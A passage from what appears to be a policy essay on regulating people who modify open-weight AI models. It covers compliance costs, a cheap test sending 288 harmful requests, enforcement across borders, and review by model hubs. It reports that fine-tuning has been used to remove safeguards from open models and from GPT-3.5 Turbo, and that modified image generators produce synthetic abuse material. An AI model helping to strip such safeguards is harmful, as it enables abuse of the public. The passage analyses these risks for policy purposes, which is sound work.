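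Compliance costs burden small firms most, and Williams and colleagues worry that direct regulation could drive some of them out of the market. To reduce that burden, they would regulate few modifiers, while Hacker and Holweg would simplify compliance.

The strength of this objection depends on the test. Sending 288 harmful requests to both A's and B's 70-billion-parameter models, with 500-token answers, would take about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, which costs about six cents at the speed and price assumed earlier. B could afford even a hundred times that, plus the cost of judging the answers. A serious test for dangerous biology needs specialists, and most modifiers may be unable to run one. It would make sense to require the cheap test widely and the expensive one only for modifications that add relevant capabilities.

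A second worry is that new duties would discourage developers from releasing weights. *Beyond the Binary* replies that many existing models may count as low-risk under a credible standard and wouldn't need to be withdrawn. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting release doesn't address the underlying weakness, because researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it. This is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services as well, but the two cases differ because OpenAI can test or withdraw a fine-tuned model on its own servers.

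National rules are hard to enforce against a modifier in another country. Williams and colleagues see voluntary guidance as a way to test requirements with less risk that companies will move abroad to avoid them. Regulators can also act against local businesses that use a foreign derivative, such as the vendor of the screening tool, but they have much less power over someone who downloads the model and runs it privately.

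Registration will do little about anonymous people who remove safeguards on purpose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish this misuse from recklessness. They want product-safety rules to address both, and say misuse may also call for protections outside the model, such as security protocols at biology laboratories. Hacker and Holweg would extend criminal liability to anyone in the chain who breaches a fundamental duty when their system is used for a serious offense.

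When someone uploads a model anonymously, the hub is often the only identifiable party before the model reaches other people. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hubs could review a model's documentation, including evidence of testing, before publishing it. They warn that this could slow down developers who publish frequent updates and might make the hub legally more like a publisher. A hub could limit both problems by reviewing only models that become popular, although by then some people would already have copies.
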